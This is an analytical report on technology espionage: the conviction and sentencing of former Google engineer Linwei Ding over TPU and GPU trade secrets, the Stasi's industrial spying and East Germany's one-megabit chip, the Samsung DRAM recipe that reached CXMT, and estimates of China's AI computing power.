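The trial's counts of files and pages come from Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. By those figures, prosecutors charged about 8% of the files and about 17% of the pages as trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), a report on the opening arguments, gives 14,000 files, which is probably a mistake for 14,000 pages.

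The jury may have accepted a much smaller number. Jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents they believed were secrets that Ding stole. MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026) summarises a March filing in which the defence said the jury did not find 97 of 112 alleged secrets proven, which would leave 15. Each of the seven theft counts covered one category of secrets, so one proven document per category would have been enough to convict on all seven.

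### What the seven categories could do

Google's AI chips are GPUs, which it buys, and Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which it designs. Prosecutors sorted the secrets by chip and by layer. The table matches each category to the factor it could raise in the formula for effective compute.

| Category | What the documents describe | Factor it could raise | What a thief would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
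| 1. TPU chip | Instruction sets, protocols and internal details of the chip's four main parts | Peak speed | A full circuit layout, an advanced factory, fast memory, a compiler |
| 2. TPU machines and systems | Design, performance and operation of the chip, the machines that hold it and the linked racks | Utilisation, chips per run | TPUs or a similar chip, and suppliers of boards, links and cooling |
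| 3. TPU software | How chips exchange data and how software shares them out between jobs | Utilisation, chips per run | TPUs, working code, engineers |
| 4. GPU machines and systems | Google's own servers and networks for GPUs | Utilisation, chips per run | GPUs, a server manufacturer, a data centre |
| 5. GPU software | How GPUs exchange data and how software shares them out between jobs | Utilisation, chips per run | GPUs, working code, engineers, a large cluster to test on |
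| 6. SmartNIC chip | Specifications for a chip on Google's network card | Utilisation | A chip designer and a factory |
| 7. SmartNIC software | Networking software that runs on the card | Utilisation | The card, or a redesign for another one |

A TPU's TensorCore does most of the multiplication in training. The TPU reads numbers from high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory placed next to the processor, and sends partial results to other TPUs over a link that Google calls the inter-chip interconnect. The SparseCore (BarnaCore in older versions) handles work in which each request uses only a few entries of a very large table, as in recommendation systems.

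The documents in category 1 include the list of commands that these parts accept. A chip designer could learn from it which operations Google found worth building into hardware, and might reach a higher peak speed with fewer failed attempts. The designer would still have to lay out billions of transistors and find someone to manufacture the chip, so Toner's warning that stolen chip designs are of little use without a leading-edge factory applies here. The chip would also need a compiler, which translates a model's code into commands for the hardware. A weak compiler can leave a fast chip idle much of the time.

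Categories 2 and 3 are tied even more closely to the TPU. Google rented out TPUs through its cloud service, so a start-up in Shanghai could not buy them for its own data centre or have them made. The general ideas in these documents might carry over to another chip, but the settings and interfaces would not.

GPUs are different because Plan C depended on them. In Google's data centres, software handles the traffic between GPUs and divides the machines among jobs. Design documents for this software could help a team avoid badly chosen architectures and get a large cluster running sooner. Of the seven categories, this one comes closest to what Zhisuan was trying to sell. Prosecutors described Google's Cluster Management System as the "brain" of its data centres because it ranks jobs and assigns them to the hardware.

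A SmartNIC is a network card with its own processing power, which takes over the work of sending and receiving data from the server's main processor. Google's version contains a chip designed to move large amounts of data with little delay, which reduces the time GPUs spend waiting for one another during training. The software in category 7 was written for Google's card, so a company using another card would have to adapt it.

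None of the seven categories covers model designs, training text or training methods, so the charged secrets could not have raised algorithmic efficiency, the only factor with no known ceiling. They could affect the chip itself, utilisation and the size of the cluster that a team can run.

The value of the stolen documents depends on how many chips the thief has, and someone with no chips gains nothing from them. Suppose that the GPU documents doubled a cluster's utilisation from 30% to 60%, which is a generous assumption. An owner of 10,000 GPUs would gain the equivalent of another 10,000, worth about $300 million at a rough price of $30,000 each. Ding and Yuan asked investors for at most $8 million, which would buy about 270 GPUs, so the documents would have given them the equivalent of another 270. Even that is too high, because a cluster of 270 chips breaks down far less often than one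 of 10,000 and loses less time waiting.

### What Google had already published

Google's engineers have published a great deal about these systems, so a thief gains only what the papers leave out. *A Domain-Specific Supercomputer for Training Deep Neural Networks* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) describes the second and third generations of the TPU, including the TensorCore, the memory and the links between chips. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) covers the fourth generation, explaining what the SparseCore does and how optical switches connect 4,096 chips and route around broken ones. It also reports that a large language model trained on the system at about 60% of peak speed on average.

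That paper came out in early April 2023, about two weeks before the last theft that prosecutors charged. Google had been using the chip since 2020, so it kept the system's general design private for about three years. Someone who stole that design in mid-2022 would have had it for less than a year before it became public.

Cluster software has a longer public history. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) explains how Google runs hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. A year earlier, Google had released Kubernetes, a free cluster manager that draws on its experience with Borg. *Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) describes software that coordinates training across thousands of TPUs, and appeared two months before Ding's first upload.

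The closest public match to category 3 is *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024). It describes how Google's software finds a failed TPU, reconnects the remaining chips around it and sends the fault for repair. It reports that the system was available 99.98% of the time and that hardware failures affected about 1% of training jobs. Google's engineers presented it in April 2024, a month after prosecutors first charged Ding.

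These papers give the architecture and the results, but not the instruction set, internal protocols or design choices in enough detail for an engineer to write compatible software. A competent team that reads them knows what to build and that it works, but must still spend months working out the details. Internal design documents would save some of that time, though the team would still have to write the code and find its faults on a real cluster. For Nvidia GPUs, a thief had even less to gain, since Nvidia sells its own networking equipment and publishes reference designs for large clusters.

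### "Skip huge parts of the design process"

In closing arguments, prosecutor Molly Priedeman said the government's expert witnesses had testified that the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process". Google had spent more than ten years and millions of dollars on the supercomputer. Defence lawyer Grant Fondo answered that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone or opened the notes after uploading them.

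Priedeman and Fondo can both be right, because Priedeman was describing what the documents could do and Fondo what Ding did. The two sides' experts disagreed more directly. Steve Novak, a defence witness, had read all 105 documents and found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate the system from them, in whole or in part. Ding's lawyer, Lora Krsulich, compared the documents to one piece of a large puzzle and said the value lay in the billions of dollars Google had put into its infrastructure.

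Novak's argument is strong against Ding's promise. Three employees could not have written and tested software for ten thousand chips, whatever they had read, and Zhisuan did not own a cluster to test it on. The argument is weaker against the prosecution's claim, because a company can skip part of the design work without being able to copy the whole system. Much of a decade of engineering goes into options that fail, and design documents record the one that worked, which is useful to a team able to build it.

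That team would have resembled a large Chinese internet company, with GPUs in its data centres and hundreds of engineers. Such companies also needed Google's papers least. ByteDance, for example, was developing its own software for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs around the same time.

Ding used Google's technology only to advertise himself. His pitch, his demonstration video and his claim to have built Google's platform all relied on it. But the firms that heard the pitch in April 2023 could get a general account of Google's systems from its papers. Sinovation asked for the implementation details missing from such an account, which Ding either could not or chose not to supply.

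### When information counts as a trade secret

US law sets three conditions for a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must have economic value, "actual or potential", because other people do not know it. And those people must not be able to find it out easily by proper means, such as reading a patent or taking a product apart. To convict someone of trade secret theft, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant meant the secret to benefit someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that the theft would injure the owner.

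These conditions do not require anyone to use the secret. The word "potential" covers even a file that the thief never opens. Fondo's point about non-use could therefore help Ding only as evidence of his intent.

The defence focused mostly on the other conditions. Many of the 105 documents were open to more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Some carried no confidentiality notice, and Krsulich told the jury that one item marked "Confidential" was a picture of a cartoon. Google had also put some of the information into patents.

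Prosecutors replied that Google used guards and badges, two-step logins, logs of file transfers, a system that watches for data leaving the network, and an agreement that every employee signs. They also said in the indictment that Google limited access to the secrets to employees whose work related to them. That is hard to reconcile with 160,000 readers, unless the limit applied only to some of the documents. The law requires only reasonable protection, and the jury took about three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts.

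If 160,000 people could open a document, a foreign intelligence service that wanted it had that many possible sources and could probably have obtained it without Ding. In that case, a lagging country's failure to use such papers may be due less to a lack of access than to a lack of means to apply them.

### Why the espionage counts failed

Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the crime will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent that belongs to one. Ding argued before the trial that this could not apply to him because no government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that argument because the statute does not mention sponsorship, Courthouse News reported.

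The charge failed because of its timing. It covered uploads from May 2022 to April 2023, but the prosecutors' best evidence of a link to the Chinese state came from autumn 2023, when Ding sought state-owned companies as customers and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer an intention in April from what Ding did in September or October (Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*).

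The December download to Ding's computer fell in the right period. But Chhabria doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen was a new theft, and he told prosecutors they had not presented it to the jury as one.

On 29 June the judge upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of espionage. He wrote that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have government ties, and that by late 2023 Ding had at most formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

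According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Twelve days later, at sentencing, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The two descriptions are consistent if the first refers to the business Ding tried to build and the second to his eleven months of careful copying. Neither is a judgement on the documents, which could be valuable even if the theft was feeble. Ding had help from a recruiter, a chairman and a start-up programme, and still produced nothing that a customer could run.

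### The price the court put on the secrets

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, the defence for three months of home confinement, and the probation office for no more than six months, according to Soha's Vietnamese report *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*.

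Reports differ on how much Ding was ordered to pay. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, relying on the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, gives restitution of just over $189,000 and a fine of $25,000. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives almost the same restitution but a fine of $2,500. Soha also gives a fine of $2,500, but restitution of more than $198,000. One of the two fine amounts has a misplaced zero, and two of the three reports give the smaller amount.

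The standard range for Ding's offence was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Chhabria thought this too light for the seriousness of the crime and imposed a longer sentence. We can infer from the range roughly what loss the court accepted, because the US Sentencing Guidelines base the range partly on the loss. Theft of trade secrets starts at offence level 6, and the level rises with the money lost. The table gives the results for a defendant with no criminal record and no other adjustments.

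| Loss | Levels added | Offence level | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,500 or less | 0 | 6 | 0–6 |
| Over $6,500 | 2 | 8 | 0–6 |
| Over $15,000 | 4 | 10 | 6–12 |
| Over $40,000 | 6 | 12 | 10–16 |
| Over $150,000 | 10 | 16 | 21–27 |
| Over $9.5 million | 20 | 26 | 63–78 |

A range of zero to six months means level 8 or below, which, on the table alone, puts the loss at $15,000 or less. The two-level reduction that some first offenders get would raise that limit to $40,000. Any increase for other reasons, such as two levels for intending to send the secrets abroad, would lower it, so the loss may well have been zero.

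The $189,000 in restitution cannot have counted as loss, because that amount would have put Ding at offense level 16. It presumably repays Google's investigation costs, which the guidelines treat separately from loss when a victim incurs them mainly to help the prosecution. The 70 months that prosecutors requested fits a loss of over $9.5 million, or a smaller loss combined with increases for factors such as abuse of trust. Ding's lawyers called the basis for the request speculative (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*).

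A gap that wide is possible because the guidelines let a judge measure the loss of a trade secret by the cost of developing the information or by how much the theft reduced its value. The first measure gives many millions of dollars for a decade of Google's engineering, while the second gives close to nothing because Google kept its files and no competitor gained from them.

The August acquittal also mattered for sentencing, because the guidelines set a minimum offense level of 14, or 15 to 21 months, for a theft meant to benefit a foreign government.

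Courts have been lenient with other engineers too. Anthony Levandowski took files from Google's self-driving car project before he went to work for Uber, and his judge called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". He was sentenced to 18 months in prison, fined $95,000 and ordered to pay $756,499 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice. Such sentences punish the conduct, so they are a poor guide to what a secret would be worth to a country that could use it.

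### A theft without a product

In October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft (Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). They included Ding's company, Zhisuan, though his lawyers had told the court before the sentencing that it was defunct. Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In February the department had begun using a law written for foreign trade-secret theft, against a Russian broker and two companies (King & Spalding (2026), *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*). Sanctions on a company that no longer operates deny China very little and probably serve mainly to warn future investors.

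The case is limited evidence on whether know-how or chips matter more. No one has shown that the documents added to China's effective compute, but Zhisuan had no cluster, no chip factory and hardly any staff, so we can infer little about what Huawei or Alibaba could do with the same files.

Ding also had little time to build a product. He incorporated Zhisuan in October 2023, and the FBI seized his computers in January 2024. Even a well-funded team would have needed longer than that to buy and install GPUs and write a cluster manager, so the lack of a product is weak evidence about how useful the documents were.

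Ding's case is also unlikely to be typical of thefts. Google's monitoring missed the main uploads, and the company learned of them only after he promoted himself on a stage in Beijing. An engineer who quietly passed the same documents to an employer with its own data centre would have been much harder to catch, and prosecutors would have struggled to show which parts of the employer's software came from Google. Court cases therefore probably overrepresent thefts like Ding's relative to those in which someone used the stolen secrets.

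Some of the evidence suggests that the documents had little value. One of the Chinese companies that considered hiring Ding worried that his experience was too specific to Google's systems. That is one company's view of one engineer, from before the rush that followed ChatGPT, but it agrees with Novak's reading of the documents. Google's systems depend on one another, and a description of one part is most useful to a reader who already has a similar system to put it in. By comparison, East Germany's chip makers, who worked from stolen Western technology in the 1980s, had a factory where they could use it.

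## Stolen chip technology that reached a factory: East Germany and CXMT

East Germany and the Chinese memory maker CXMT both brought stolen hardware know-how into factories. For two decades East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, collected industrial secrets in the West and passed them to state companies. Its records are thorough enough for economists to estimate what the secrets were worth. Even so, East Germany's best-known chip never went into mass production. CXMT opened in 2016 and now sells about a tenth of the world's DRAM, the working memory of computers, and its chips are in short supply. South Korean courts have convicted former Samsung employees over the leak of Samsung's manufacturing process to CXMT.

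### What two decades of spying were worth

Staff at the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch logged every technical document, sample and report that came in from the West in a database called SIRA. Each entry gave the date, the informant's code name and keywords. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) linked these entries to the performance of East and West German industries. An earlier version (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) reports 189,725 entries from 2,968 informants, most of them engineers and other mid-ranking employees. Half of the informants delivered four items or fewer, while one man at the East German embassy in Washington delivered 5,344.

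The two economists matched the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 industries, so that an entry tagged "microcomputer" counted towards electronics. They then calculated each industry's total factor productivity, which is the output it gets from a given number of workers and amount of machinery. A factory that adopts a better process raises its productivity without hiring anyone. The gap between the two countries is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity, and the main equation explains how it changed over three years:

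**change in gap = ρ × stolen items per million euros of output + η × difference in patents + θ × present gap + industry effect + period effect**

The stolen items are those from the previous three years. The industry effect removes each industry's usual trend, and the period effect removes whatever moved all industries at once. The estimate therefore compares, for example, the chemical industry when spies sent a lot about it with the same industry when they sent little. The estimate of ρ is −0.049, so each extra item per million euros of output shrank the gap by about 5% over the next three years. An industry whose information flow was one standard deviation above normal closed about seven points of the gap.

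That comparison could mislead if the flow of secrets depended on how fast an industry was moving. A burst of West German inventions would widen the gap and also give spies more to steal, making espionage look less useful than it was. The Stasi might also have sent new informants to industries that planners expected to catch up or fall behind. Glitz and Meyersson therefore used informants already in place in 1970, before later priorities took shape, to estimate the flow, and got a ρ of −0.066. They also used the drop in information after productive informants stopped reporting, probably because they had retired, changed jobs or feared exposure, and got a ρ of −0.121. As a check, they tested whether the stolen information predicted West Germany's gap with 18 other developed countries, which never received the documents. Only Luxembourg showed a significant link, in the opposite direction.

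By the 2020 estimate, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without espionage. Twenty years of spying therefore raised it by a factor of about 1.15. According to the working paper, West Germany was about 2.9 times as productive in 1989, so espionage lifted East Germany from roughly 30% of the Western level to 35%. The branch's last chief put its yearly operating budget in the late 1980s at 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks. The Stasi estimated the yearly benefit at more than 1.5 billion East German marks, so the programme would have paid for itself even if that figure was ten times too high.

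The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Ordinary significance tests are too lenient with only 16 industries, so Glitz and Meyersson add a stricter one. The main estimate passes it, but their online appendix shows that the two alternative estimates do not. Over five-year periods, ρ falls to −0.034 and is not reliably different from zero. It also loses significance when they divide the number of items by workers instead of output.

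A small share of the documents seems to have produced most of the benefit. From 1980 the Stasi graded what it received, and only 2.8% of the graded items earned the top mark, "very valuable". According to the working paper's estimates, one of these had over 70 times the effect of an average item. Items graded "valuable" or "average value", nine in ten of those graded, had no measurable effect. The grades are imperfect, since items graded as low value also seemed to help. Still, the pattern suggests that the number of pages stolen, such as the 14,000 that Linwei Ding copied at Google, is a poor guide to a theft's value.

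Espionage also helped most where East Germany was already close behind. In their working paper, Glitz and Meyersson split the observations into four groups by the size of the initial gap. From the smallest gap to the largest, the estimates of ρ are −0.388, −0.128, −0.065 and −0.032, and the last is not reliably different from zero. They suggest that engineers in the more advanced industries could use Western technology in their own production.

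Industries that received more stolen information later did less research of their own. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with about 0.16 fewer patent applications per million euros of output, half the East German average. Some of this decline saved money, because nobody needs to reinvent a stolen process. The Stasi estimated the savings in research spending at about 75 million marks. But a country that stops doing research loses people who could understand the technology it steals next. Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" and not a way to lead, according to OODA Loop.

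### The one-megabit chip

Two-thirds of the intelligence items that Glitz and Meyersson could match to an industry concerned computers and electronics, yet East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany in that sector still grew. West Germany was 4.8 times as productive in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989. They estimate that the 1989 ratio would have been 6.6 without espionage.

East Germany's early copying of Western computers went well. By 1970 its engineers had obtained and taken apart more than a dozen, including IBM's 360, and by 1973 the state company Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year. Memory chips were harder to copy. In 1977 the ruling party's Central Committee learned that the country was up to nine years behind in microelectronics, according to *On the way to world class* (Marotz, 2021). The committee responded with more espionage and billions of marks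 for research.

On 11 February 1986 the Politburo, the party's highest body, decided to develop a one-megabit memory chip, which could store about 35 typewritten pages. That November Wolfgang Biermann, the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena, filed a numbered order with the Stasi for "documents and samples of the 1-megabit chip". Companies often sent the Stasi such requests, and Zeiss was such a good customer that it had a Stasi branch office on its premises.

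The known deliveries came in the four months before officials presented the finished chip, the U61000, to the country's leader, Erich Honecker, on 12 September 1988. SIRA records information on making highly integrated circuits on 27 May, a sample memory chip on 22 June, and "the technology for the 1-megabit chip" on 3 September. The September documents arrived too late to have shaped the U61000, though earlier deliveries may have.

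The Siemens and Toshiba designs also did not suit East Germany's existing technology and production lines, so the engineers soon found them unusable, according to Jungle World, a German weekly. A chip design is made for particular machines, because the width of a line depends on what the lithography equipment can print, and the order of the layers depends on how the etching and coating machines behave. The Western embargo stopped East Germany from buying those machines, so Zeiss and another state company, Elektromat Dresden, had to build their own electron-beam writers, coating machines, ion-beam etchers and lithography equipment to make the chip.

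The engineers had working samples in under three years, but a chip maker's profit depends on the share of good chips on each wafer, the silicon disc that holds hundreds of them. A factory raises that share by processing many wafers and finding out what ruins the chips. Dresden had made the U61000 only in small numbers when East Germany ceased to exist in October 1990. According to a catalogue entry by the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum, a computer museum, employees swapped the chip meant for Honecker for a similar part shortly before the ceremony, and one of them kept the original.

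By then Western companies were developing four-megabit chips. In October 1989 Gerhard Schürer, head of the state planning commission, told the leadership that East German microelectronics cost several times the international level and needed subsidies of more than three billion marks a year. Stolen documents could not bring down the cost of making each chip.

Historians judge the programme more harshly than the economists do. Kristie Macrakis, who studied the Stasi's technical espionage, told a source cited by OODA Loop that the programme stalled on the memory chip, which needed far more spies and embargoed goods than earlier projects. Zatlin's *Out of Sight* uses the career of the spy Gerhardt Ronneberger to argue that the Stasi was better at observing than at interpreting what it saw. Both views are compatible with the 13.3% figure, because a programme can raise the productivity of the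 average industry and still fail at the most difficult product, which was the one the leadership cared about most.

### Samsung's recipe at CXMT

CXMT started in the Chinese city of Hefei in June 2016 with about $1.9 billion of government money. It had no research facilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, which summarises court documents obtained by the Korean outlet NoCut News. The prosecution says CXMT's plan, called Project Hefei, was to obtain Samsung's manufacturing recipe by September 2016, hire key engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and make 10,000 wafers a month from August 2018.

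The target was Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process, then an advanced generation. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Are Samsung, CXMT headed for an international legal showdown over chip secrets?*, Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.2 billion) over five years to develop it. The central document, the Process Recipe Plan, lists about 600 manufacturing steps in order, with the equipment, materials and method for each, including the machines' suppliers and model numbers.

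CXMT hired a former Samsung department head, Kim, to lead development. Prosecutors say that it recruited through shell companies, moved staff between offices, and agreed that anyone arrested or banned from travelling would warn the others with four heart emoji. In August 2016, they say, the new team tried to work from the engineers' memories of the Samsung process, but those memories weren't good enough. The team was probably trying to write the process down, since the company was two months old and had no laboratory, though Tom's Hardware describes this as an attempt to make wafers.

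The next month a Samsung process engineer, Park, allegedly copied the recipe by hand onto 12 pages of notes, about 50 steps to a page, and carried them out of the building. CXMT then wrote its own version and gave it to its specialists, many of whom had worked at Samsung. The prosecution says they should have recognised the recipe as Samsung's at once, because it contained notation that only Samsung used.

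Prosecutors believe the recipe shortened CXMT's development, but they have not published a figure for the time saved, and the dates allow different readings. CXMT began producing DRAM in 2019 with a coarser, 22-nanometre-class process and reached the 18-nanometre class only in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM*. That was five years later than planned and seven years after the theft. An established company normally takes three to five years to develop a new generation, so the recipe did not make CXMT faster than Samsung had been.

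But Samsung developed its process with decades of earlier generations behind it, and CXMT had none. Tom's Hardware notes that a new memory factory usually takes two to four years to get running, not counting research. For a company that started with an empty site, production in three years is fast. The fairest comparison would be a Chinese start-up with the same money and engineers but without the recipe, and no such company exists. CXMT said in 2019 that it had designed its first chips entirely in-house.

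### What the courts have decided

Korean courts have established that the leak happened, but much of the wider story still rests on prosecutors' claims or on the word of a convicted man.

| Claim | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Samsung's 18-nanometre process information reached CXMT and people used it there | The Seoul High Court found Jeon, a former Samsung researcher, guilty of leaking and using it |
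| Park copied the recipe onto 12 pages | Investigators' finding; Park is wanted through Interpol |
| CXMT's chief executive at the time ordered Korean staff to bring Samsung's recipes | Jeon's testimony |
| CXMT intended to steal the technology from its founding | Prosecutors' case, supported by Jeon's testimony |
| CXMT also obtained SK hynix's process information from a supplier in return for equipment orders | Prosecutors' allegation |
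| The stolen recipe played a large part in CXMT's 2023 breakthrough | Prosecutors' belief |
| The leak helped China develop high-bandwidth memory | Korean authorities' statement |

A court sentenced Kim to seven years in prison in February 2025, and an appeal court cut this to six that July because he had cooperated (Financial News' *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced* (2025)). The Supreme Court sent the case back, and in April 2026 he received six years and four months and a fine of 200 million won.

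Jeon also received a seven-year sentence in April 2026. The Seoul High Court reduced it to five years on 22 October, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*. He had overseen equipment investment at CXMT, which paid him about 2.9 billion won (roughly $2 million) over six years. Earlier reports named him as the person who copied the recipe, but the investigators' findings now point to Park. Jeon denied everything at his first trial, then confessed and testified that the chief executive, David Wang, had threatened to report Korean employees to their own government if they did not hand over Samsung's recipes. The court treated his testimony in another CXMT case as a mitigating factor, so he had an incentive to blame his employer, though his account may still be true.

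Yang, who ran the second phase of CXMT's development, is still on trial, as are the former leaders of the teams for eight key processes. Even the reduced sentences are far longer than Ding's.

Profit's *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026) reported that CXMT did not respond to a request for comment when Jeon was sentenced. Samsung has not announced a suit against CXMT. A case before the US International Trade Commission, which can ban imports made with stolen secrets, would not depend on the Korean verdicts. Samsung's display subsidiary brought such a case against the Chinese screen maker BOE. In July 2025 a preliminary ruling found that BOE had misappropriated the subsidiary's secrets and recommended a ban of nearly 15 years, and the two companies settled that November. Korean reports suggest that BOE agreed to pay for a licence.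 A company that sells abroad can therefore face an import ban or licence fees for using a stolen secret, even years after the theft.

### Machines, people and a market

CXMT and East Germany differed most clearly in their access to equipment. Samsung's recipe specified the machines it ran on, and in 2016 a Chinese company could order them. The United States did not restrict sales of equipment for DRAM of 18 nanometres or finer until October 2022. A step that worked on a particular etching machine in Korea had a good chance of working on the same model in Hefei, after adjustment. East German engineers had Siemens and Toshiba designs but none of the machines needed to use them.

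CXMT also hired people who had run the process. If the prosecution's account is right, the engineers on its first attempt had the skill but couldn't recall hundreds of settings, which the recipe supplied. The recipe alone would probably have helped much less, because someone has to notice when a layer is too thick and know which of the last fifty steps to suspect. The Stasi's informants mostly stayed in their Western jobs and sent papers, so an engineer in Dresden with a question about a document could only request more material and wait.

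What the money could buy also mattered. East Germany spent billions in a currency that could not buy embargoed machines. CXMT's $1.9 billion was modest for a memory maker, but it could buy both equipment and engineers.

CXMT also had time to recover from its delays. Seven years passed between the theft and the 18-nanometre chip, and a backer that insisted on the planned date would have given up in 2018. East Germany had four and a half years between the Politburo's decision and the date the state ceased to exist.

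Finally, CXMT had buyers. Its share of the world DRAM market rose from about 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 10% a year later, when demand from AI caused a memory shortage. PC makers including Dell and HP were considering its chips. In a shortage, customers buy chips they would otherwise reject, so the jump in share reflects demand at least as much as know-how. But higher sales also give CXMT more practice, because it makes more wafers. East Germany developed its chip partly to keep exporting machinery, which gave it much less practice at making chips.

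The two cases differed in all these ways at once, so they can't show how much each difference contributed. Equipment is the most likely to have been decisive, because without it the stolen designs were unusable regardless of money, skill or demand.

### How far espionage can help with complex technology

The slow progress in both cases fits the argument of *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argue that a rising country could once save time and money by copying the leaders but no longer can. Many scholars of international relations believe this "advantage of backwardness" still exists. Before the First World War, Germany was able to build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China has struggled to match American stealth fighters, even with help from cyber-espionage.

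In an essay for War on the Rocks, the Gillis attribute this to complexity. A modern weapon has so many interacting parts that tiny flaws can make the whole system fail. Designers find these flaws through years of testing and refinement. What they learn is largely tacit and held by teams more than by any one engineer, so a thief who copies every drawing still misses it. The Soviet Union's experience fits this argument. Its spies often succeeded, but the technology they stole frequently led to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017).

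CXMT copied a chip process, which is about as complex as technology gets, so one reply to the Gillis is that tacit knowledge can move when people do. Their argument holds best for hackers who download files and less well for a company that offers a whole team several times their salaries, which a government recruiting fighter engineers usually can't do.

Another reply is that the Gillis' standard of success, matching the best weapons in the world, is fair for stealth aircraft but not for memory chips. A slightly worse aircraft may be shot down, while memory chips that are a generation old still sell. A follower can therefore gain a great deal from espionage without catching up, and the East German results show such a gain in ordinary industries. The claim that imitation "no longer saves time or money" is too strong as a general rule, though it may hold for fighters. Horowitz and Pasandideh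 (2019), in *Correspondence*, also disputed the article in the same journal, several years before the Korean trials produced their evidence.

The Gillis' argument is better supported for the most advanced technology. Espionage did not bring East Germany to the frontier in chips, and CXMT reached the 18-nanometre class seven years after obtaining the recipe. Both cases suggest that stolen know-how narrows the gap with the leaders, but that closing the rest of it takes practice.

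### Why 13.3% is not a forecast for AI

Glitz and Meyersson see limits on how far their result applies to other times and places. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the BSE, the Barcelona research institute where one of them worked, lists East Germany's planned economy, the trade embargo and changes in spying methods since then. The two researchers still expect the findings to be relevant to countries with strong central governments, such as China and Russia.

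The embargo may matter most. East Germany had little Western trade or investment, and few Western engineers moved there, so stealing a document was often its only way to learn a technique. Chinese AI developers can legally obtain much of what a spy could steal.

Algorithmic secrets should be easier to use than a chip recipe because a follower can usually apply them on the chips it already has. AI developers can also test a stolen idea in days, while a wafer takes months to pass through hundreds of steps.

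Espionage helped most in industries that were close behind, and Chinese developers are only months behind the leaders, which also suggests larger gains. They still spend heavily on their own experiments, so there is little sign so far that copying has displaced research as it did in East Germany.

Theft gains a follower less time when the leaders improve quickly. In the average West German industry, productivity grew by 2.5% every three years, so a multiplier of 1.15 equaled about 17 years of the leader's progress. AI leaders increase their effective compute 15-fold a year, so the same multiplier equals 19 days of their progress. Productivity and effective compute measure different things, so the comparison is only an illustration. But to noticeably reduce its lag, a follower in AI needs to steal a secret far better than the average Stasi document and use it within weeks.

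## Huawei's AI systems and China's supply of computing power

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, but it lacks factories that can make advanced chips in quantity and enough fast memory. It has tried to make up for both shortages by linking hundreds of weaker chips into one machine, so its systems are the clearest test of whether systems know-how can replace better chips.

### Where China's computing power comes from

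Analysts add up chips of different speeds in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5. The unit doesn't account for memory, connections between chips or software, so it overstates the useful computing power of chips that are hard to keep busy.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in spring 2026 that China had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents across all channels, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

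| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | 16% |
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from demand for AI in China and also came to 2.8 million, though its author admits to a lot of guessing.

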